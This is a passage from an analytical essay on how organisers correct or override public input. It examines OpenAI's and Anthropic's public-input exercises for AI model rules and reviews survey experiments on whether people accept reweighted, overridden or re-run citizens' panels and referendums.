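This loop corrected the company's rules to fit the public's answers. But it resembles trying every set of weights and publishing the best one, because a program that keeps the highest-scoring of many wordings will partly fit the quirks of these 1,000 people and this ranker. OpenAI could have checked for this by testing the selected wordings on answers from new participants, but it reports no such test.

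In the human-first loop, a researcher read the participants' answers as a whole and proposed changes. A reasoning model then judged whether the participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or did not address it. OpenAI found that the researcher noticed things the automated loop missed. In one conversation, for example, she could infer that participants would want the model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a researcher with this much freedom to interpret answers could also find what she hoped to find, and the reasoning model checks only the changes she proposes.

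OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. It lists this as a limitation and says that finding out would require going back to them. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) describes earlier pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, so asking people about rules was clearly practical. Going back to the participants would have been a re-run that favoured no side, because they could have rejected a misreading in either direction.

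### What internal review accepted and refused

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, considering participants' preferences alongside its safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that could not be identified from their answers, such as mass manipulation. It distinguished clarifications, where participants wanted what the Spec already intended, from changes of principle. It also said it was less likely to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy, where the company's authority overrides that of developers and users.

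OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the announcement, lists one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not. The adopted change, which LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports, concerned political content. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content", while the new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of topic, politician or party. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them.

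Many participants wanted the model to write more tailored political content. OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its own intentions but needed more research and product work first.

The proposal OpenAI adopted clarified an existing rule, while the other two would have made the models more permissive. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but in these the public's answers did not lead OpenAI to make any change it did not already want.

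OpenAI would have had little reason to mention the danger of mass targeting if participants had asked for *less* tailored political content. Its concern was therefore with the content of the proposal, which it judged by the likely effect on society rather than by what participants preferred. On the erotica proposal, by contrast, OpenAI agreed with participants about the aim but could not yet carry it out. It published no condition for ending the delay, so outsiders cannot easily tell an indefinite postponement from a refusal.

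OpenAI also had a reason that was closer to a claim of estimation error. Participants compared responses one conversation at a time and did not consider wider effects, such as political persuasion at scale or the safety of children. Preferring a tailored message in one conversation does not mean endorsing a system that could send a different one to every voter. The objection is fair, but it applies to all the evidence, including the 80% agreement and the clarification that OpenAI adopted. If OpenAI treats the narrow questions as a defect only when the answers are unwelcome, its correction depends on the outcome. OpenAI could have avoided this by explaining the wider risks to participants and asking all the questions again.

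The steps in the two exercises can be sorted by the standard they relied on, much like the reasons for correcting the city's vote:

| Step | Kind of step | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic invited only people familiar with AI | Estimation, but of a narrower public | Answers from people it screened out |
| Anthropic removed duplicates and nonsense | Execution rule | The removed statements and the criteria |
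| Anthropic removed demands the model could not meet | Independent standard: feasibility | The removed statements, with votes on them |
| Anthropic ranked statements by group-aware consensus | Independent standard: agreement across groups | The released votes |
| Anthropic stopped at 95 ideas | Execution rule | The released votes and a second count of ideas |
| Anthropic merged and reworded statements | Estimation of what participants meant | Participants' opinion of the final wording |
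| OpenAI used a model to apply the Spec | Estimation of where people and the Spec disagree | The same comparison with other models |
| OpenAI's automated loop kept changes that raised agreement | Estimation of what participants preferred | Answers from new participants |
| OpenAI's researcher proposed changes | Estimation of what participants meant | Participants' opinion of the proposals |
| OpenAI refused tailored political content | Independent standard: harm to society | Limits published before the exercise |
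| OpenAI deferred erotica | Independent standard: readiness | A condition for ending the delay |

### The case for the companies

These were research trials, and the companies presented them that way. Anthropic told participants that the process would produce rules for training an AI chatbot, and it did train one. OpenAI called its work an early-stage experiment. Neither account includes a promise like Macron's to pass on the proposals unfiltered. A company that asks for advice may decline some of it, as a council may with an advisory panel, if it presents that decision as its own.

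A company also has good reasons to keep the final decision on safety. If its model helps to manipulate an election, the company will have to answer for it, not the 1,000 anonymous participants. Some of the people most at risk from a permissive rule, such as children, were probably not on the panel. OpenAI had also limited political content before it saw the answers. The old wording permitted only general content, so OpenAI kept an existing rule when it refused to allow tailored content.

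OpenAI also disclosed which popular proposals it had turned down and why. If it had published only the 80% figure and the change it adopted, few readers would have known that anything was missing.

This defence is strong on the companies' right to refuse results but weaker on how they used that right, because neither company describes giving participants a list of results it would not accept. Such a list would have worked like the city's published requirement to keep access for ambulances, and it would have spared participants from giving opinions on questions that were not open.

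The records also differ in what outsiders can repeat, although both companies released their participants' answers. A critic can use Anthropic's data to recalculate the ranking and redraw the cut-off. With OpenAI's data, a critic can run another model as the ranker but cannot repeat the internal review, in which people decided which proposals to refuse. OpenAI worries that the automated parts of its process may lack legitimacy because people find them hard to interpret, but the internal review is the part outsiders are least able to examine.

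### Anthropic's 2026 survey

Anthropic's Public Record survey of nearly 52,000 Americans involved a more conventional correction. YouGov conducted the survey in November and December 2025, and Anthropic published the first results in June 2026. YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people in most states, whatever their population, and about 500 in a few of the smallest. The answers therefore had to be weighted to match each state's share of the national population, so a Californian's answer counts for far more than an Alaskan's.

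The margins of error Anthropic published show the loss of precision. The national margin is 0.6 points, which is what a sample of about 27,000 equally weighted people would give, though roughly twice that many answered. Wyoming's margin is 9.1 points, equivalent to about 116 equally weighted people, although every state had at least 232 respondents. Anthropic accepted a less precise national figure in exchange for separate estimates for every state.

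The demographic weights are meant to make the sample represent all residents aged 16 and over, but the survey could reach only internet users. If people who don't use the internet are like those who never use AI at work, and so worry more about job losses, the reported national figure of 64% is slightly too low.

That figure also depends on how Anthropic defined "worried", as well as on weighting. Respondents rated their worry on a five-point scale, and Anthropic counted anyone who chose one of the top four points as worried. A stricter definition would have produced a smaller number from the same answers. Anthropic states the rule in its appendix.

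All these steps help estimate what Americans think now, and nothing in the method tests whether those views are right. Anthropic also reported embarrassing results, such as the finding that only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Anthropic connects the answers to its proposals for government policy, such as mandatory safety testing, and not to Claude's constitution. Because the answers set no rules for its models, Anthropic never had to decide whether to overrule them.

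### The October 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI's next large revision of its rules can help show whether public input had become a regular part of the process. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was investing in public feedback mechanisms such as collective alignment. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

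There is no public sign that a panel helped choose these values. OpenAI presented the revision as a response to more capable models, which need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the announcement without mentioning a survey or panel, and reports only that the company will keep improving the Spec as it learns from research, real-world use and feedback. "Feedback" could include the 2025 rankings, and wording that OpenAI adopted then may well have survived. But the company has not linked any of the October changes to the participants' answers, so outsiders cannot trace any connection.

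At least one of those changes was well suited to a public panel. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice but objected that OpenAI had removed or played down kindness, curiosity and love of humanity. OpenAI described most of what it removed as style guidance and said that a model's style should adapt to what people prefer. Anthropic's participants had voted on similar qualities three years earlier, and under their constitution, responses were to be friendly, courteous and kind.

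## Survey experiments on whether people accept corrected or overridden results

A city that corrects its panel's vote needs residents to accept the result. Political scientists study this with survey experiments. They give people slightly different accounts of how a decision was made, then ask how fair it was and how willing they are to accept it.

The answers measure perceived legitimacy, the extent to which people regard a decision as fair and are willing to accept it. They don't show whether the decision was justified, that is, whether the organiser had good reason for it. The winners who sued when the US State Department voided its visa lottery thought they had been wronged, although the draw had broken the law. Residents may be content with a reweighted vote only because they don't know the organiser chose the weights after seeing the result.

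### Panels that do not match the public

Germann (2025), in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, tested how 1,308 Irish adults reacted to unbalanced panels. They read about a universal basic income of €200 a week, said whether they supported it, and then learned that parliament had decided against their side. Some read that parliament had acted alone, and others that a randomly selected panel had first recommended the same decision. The panel either mirrored the population or was off by 5 or 20 percentage points, with too many graduates or too many people who disagreed with the respondent.

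| Panel in the story | Change in perceived fairness | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored the population | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| 5 points too many graduates | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| 5 points too many from the other side | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 20 points too many graduates | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 20 points too many from the other side | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The changes are relative to a decision by parliament alone, and 0.17 is about 60% of a standard deviation. A balanced panel made losing a good deal easier to accept, but a 5-point imbalance removed at least about half of that benefit. Respondents with degrees reacted to a surplus of graduates much like everyone else did, so they were not simply favoring people like themselves.

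These reactions do not correspond to faults in the procedure. If half of a city's adults have some trait, a fair draw of 100 people will miss the correct share by 5 points or more about 37% of the time. On a panel that works as a pure procedure, such an imbalance is not a defect, yet respondents rated panels lower for it. Germann did not test whether reweighting would restore those ratings. All the respondents had also lost, so the experiment cannot show whether winners overlook an imbalance.

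Reactions to real panels have been weaker. In 2022, while Luxembourg's government was holding a citizens' assembly on climate change, researchers asked about 2,250 residents how likely they were to accept recommendations from such a body, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most respondents first read one of six true facts about the members, such as that 40% had a master's degree, compared with 30% of the population, or that 80% were satisfied with the government, compared with 60% of the public. None of these facts significantly changed average acceptance from the 6.2 among people who read no such fact. In a Finnish experiment with 2,992 people, also based on a real climate panel, information about the panel's organiser, composition and competence did not affect general trust in it.

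Some groups in Luxembourg did react. People who had been doubtful about such assemblies became half a point more accepting when they read that the assembly's share of Luxembourg nationals matched the population's. People who had welcomed them became less accepting when they read about three of the imbalances. The researchers made twelve such comparisons, and chance alone would make fewer than one significant on average, so the four significant results are probably not all due to chance, though any one of them could be.

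Timing may explain part of the contrast with Ireland. The Luxembourg respondents answered before the assembly had recommended anything, while the Irish respondents had just learned that they had lost. An imbalance may bother people more once it gives them grounds to reject a decision they dislike. But the experiments also differed in country, topic and whether the panel was real, so this is only a conjecture.

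### Members who seem "like me"

People may also accept a panel because they think its members are like them. In 2019, 49 people in Northern Ireland spent a day discussing whether the region should stay in the United Kingdom or join a united Ireland, and on average they favoured staying. Researchers then asked 1,018 other residents how far the members were people like them, with similar experiences and backgrounds. On a scale from 0 to 10, respondents rated the members 6.1 on average and politicians 2.5. The researchers controlled for respondents' own views on staying in the UK and found that each extra point of similarity was associated with about 0.6 of a point more willingness to accept the panel's conclusion.

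This was a survey, not an experiment, so perceived similarity may not be the cause of acceptance. Trusting people might both see others as more like themselves and accept more decisions. But respondents rated similarity before they saw the panel's conclusion, so dislike of the conclusion cannot have lowered their ratings. They also wanted the other side included. Unionists, who favour staying in the UK, rated the importance of including nationalists at 7.8 out of 10, compared with 8.7 for including unionists.

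In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, people in the UK chose between hypothetical panel members, and shared politics and views on the issue mattered more to them than shared demographics. An organiser who reweights by age and education may therefore be correcting for differences that residents care less about than differences in politics or opinion.

### Advice that governments adopt or ignore

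Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, studied what happens when a government overrides a panel. They showed 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, a mock newspaper article about how to spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, 50 randomly selected citizens recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without a panel.

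All effects are on seven-point scales, relative to a government that decided alone. When the government adopted both measures, respondents rated the process 0.64 points fairer and were 0.45 points more willing to accept the decision. When it adopted neither, fairness fell by 0.64 points and acceptance by 0.53, so ignoring the panel was worse than never consulting one. Adopting only one of the two measures also seemed to do slight harm, although Van Dijk and Lefevere treat that result as exploratory. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reports a milder penalty in Ireland, where the benefit of holding a panel disappeared when the authorities did not follow its advice.

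The Flemish experiment also shows how people react to an override that suits them. Respondents had ranked eight transport measures beforehand, and the articles picked measures at random, so a government that ignored the panel sometimes chose what a respondent wanted. Respondents who got what they wanted this way still rated the process as less fair than a decision by the government alone, but they were not significantly less willing to accept the decision. People can apparently consider an override unfair and still accept it because they like the result.

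The respondents came from a volunteer panel that was older, more male and better educated than the Flemish population. Van Dijk and Lefevere did not vary the government's reasons, so we cannot tell from their results whether people distinguish a government that finds a flaw in the selection from one that dislikes the advice. Giving reasons probably helps, because Swedish researchers found that politicians gained more acceptance for a decision by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion. However, people who disliked the decision were reluctant to believe that anyone had listened to them.

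### The weight of the preferred outcome

The broadest evidence on winning and losing comes from Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, who ran 28 experiments in Sweden. In most, people read about a decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. The researchers varied who made the decision, or how, and whether it matched what the respondent wanted. A simplified version of their model has two equations:

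$$F=aP+cW,\qquad A=bF+dW$$

Here $P$ is 1 if the procedure was the fairer of two, $W$ is 1 if the respondent got the preferred outcome, $F$ is how fair the respondent thought the procedure was, and $A$ is willingness to accept the decision. A fairer procedure raises acceptance by $ab$, through perceived fairness. Winning raises acceptance by $cb+d$, with $cb$ arising because winners see the procedure as fairer and $d$ because they like the outcome.

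The total effect of winning was consistently about twice that of the procedure. Winning also made people rate the procedure as fairer in 25 of the 27 main experiments. Most participants in those experiments were school students aged 16 to 19, but the pattern also held among the 1,001 Swedish adults in the remaining experiment, which concerned a proposed ban on begging. Respondents in the two general-population experiments of *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* also found a decision much more acceptable when it favoured them.

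The procedure still had an effect in most of the Swedish experiments. Esaiasson and colleagues also measured acceptance of single decisions, and they suggest that fair procedures may build trust in the authorities over time.

### Votes held twice

No published experiment appears to have tested how people react when an organiser re-runs a citizens' panel or redraws a lottery. The closest is one of the Swedish experiments, in which school classes each received about $290 and decided whether to donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a class celebration. In some classes, the experimenters sided with the option that had lost the first vote and made the students vote again, which is what critics accused the Irish government of doing over the Nice and Lisbon treaties. Those students rated the procedure as less fair and were less willing to accept the decision. Their lower fairness ratings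 did not fully explain their lower acceptance.

That experiment shows that people dislike a re-run when the organiser openly favours one side, but not how they would react to a second panel under a neutral rule. The whole class voted each time, so there was no sampling error to reduce.

Remain and Leave supporters in Britain disagreed sharply about whether a second referendum on EU membership was appropriate. In *Political Participation Under Uncertain Norms*, Fetzer, Hensel and colleagues (2026) report asking 644 people this question in November 2019, while politicians were debating the proposal. On a five-point scale, 50% of Remain supporters and 3% of Leave supporters agreed that it was appropriate. On a two-point scale, the figures were 91% and 15%. The question was about procedure, but people largely answered according to which side a new vote might help. Remain supporters also had a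 reason besides losing to want another vote, because nobody had known the terms of departure in 2016. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how the same people would have answered after a narrow Remain victory.

In a larger survey of 4,295 people, Fetzer and colleagues told some respondents that many people on their side were very uncertain about the question. Those respondents became more willing to support the campaign that was less popular on their side, but their private opinions barely changed. Public support for a re-run may therefore partly reflect what people think their side expects of them.

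Arguments for voting again usually cite turnout and the size of the majority. LSE's *How turnout majority size and outcome affect whether citizens think the result* (2019) describes a Norwegian study in which both influenced whether people thought a government should implement a referendum result, particularly among those on the losing side.

A re-run can reduce acceptance even when it confirms the first result. Kern, Marien and Muradova (2021) simulated repeated referendum defeats for 2,146 Irish citizens and found that satisfaction with the process and acceptance of the decision fell as the defeats accumulated. If a city's second panel agrees with its first, the evidence for the majority view is stronger, but residents on the other side have lost twice and may be less willing to accept the result.

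### Public approval as evidence of a fair correction

Suppose the city weights its panel's vote by car ownership, which lowers support for closing the centre from 58% to 47%, and then asks residents whether the correction was fair. In earlier surveys, 40% of residents supported the closure, so 60% like the corrected result. If 70% of those who like the result and 30% of those who dislike it call the correction fair, overall approval is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%. If the same rule had instead turned a defeat for the closure into a victory, approval would have been 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%, so whether a majority approves of the rule depends on which side it helps.

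These percentages are invented, but the experiments give good reason to expect some gap between people who like a result and people who do not. Majority approval is therefore weak evidence that a correction was fair. Judging corrections by majority approval also favours those that bring a panel back towards what the public already thought, which defeats the purpose of a panel meant to find out what people would think after two weekends of study.

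The organiser could learn more from residents who dislike the corrected result. If most of them still call the weighting fair, they are judging against their own interest, as the Flemish respondents did when they criticised an override that gave them what they wanted. She could also ask residents whether the weighting rule is fair before the panel votes, when nobody knows which side it will help.

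Researchers could measure the gap directly by telling half their respondents that weighting by car ownership had turned 58% support into 47%, and the other half that it had turned 42% into 53%. Any difference in approval among people with the same opinion of the closure would come from the direction of the change, because the rule and its rationale would be identical. Researchers could also vary whether respondents are told that the city announced the weights in advance, to measure how much precommitment affects approval.

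### Whether people comply

A correction that is easy to justify can still fail if people refuse to accept it. A road closure, for example, works only if drivers obey it and the next council does not immediately reverse it. Cees van der Eijk and Jonathan Rose argue that democracy depends on "loser's consent", meaning that disappointed voters still recognise a result as legitimate. Such consent can weaken. *‘You Can’t Always Get What You Want’* followed voters through five referendums in Bavaria, Finland and the Netherlands and found that losers' support for holding referendums fell in nearly all cases, while winners' support hardly rose.

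An online experiment also provides some evidence about behaviour. In *Corrupted Votes and Rule Compliance* (Apffelstaedt and Freundt, 2018), participants elected rules of conduct and then chose whether to follow them. In some versions, participants had to pay for their vote to count, were offered money to vote differently, or lost their vote because their household income was low. Compliance was significantly lower in these versions, but only when following the elected rule meant acting for the benefit of others. A ban on driving into the city centre is roughly this kind of rule for car owners.

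The organiser therefore has a practical reason to use rules that residents regard as fair and to explain any correction she makes. But the need for compliance does not show that a correction brought the panel closer to its target, or that she was entitled to make it. Estlund's requirement that a procedure be acceptable from all reasonable points of view does not make residents' acceptance proof of either, because a point of view can be reasonable without being popular, and people may accept a procedure only because they know little about it.

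An organiser who cared only about acceptance could keep quiet about a panel's flaws. Germann notes that Ireland's citizens' assembly of 2016 to 2018 had too many middle-class, upper-class and highly educated members, and that the Irish media hardly discussed this imbalance. The lack of coverage may have protected the assembly's reputation without making its membership more representative.
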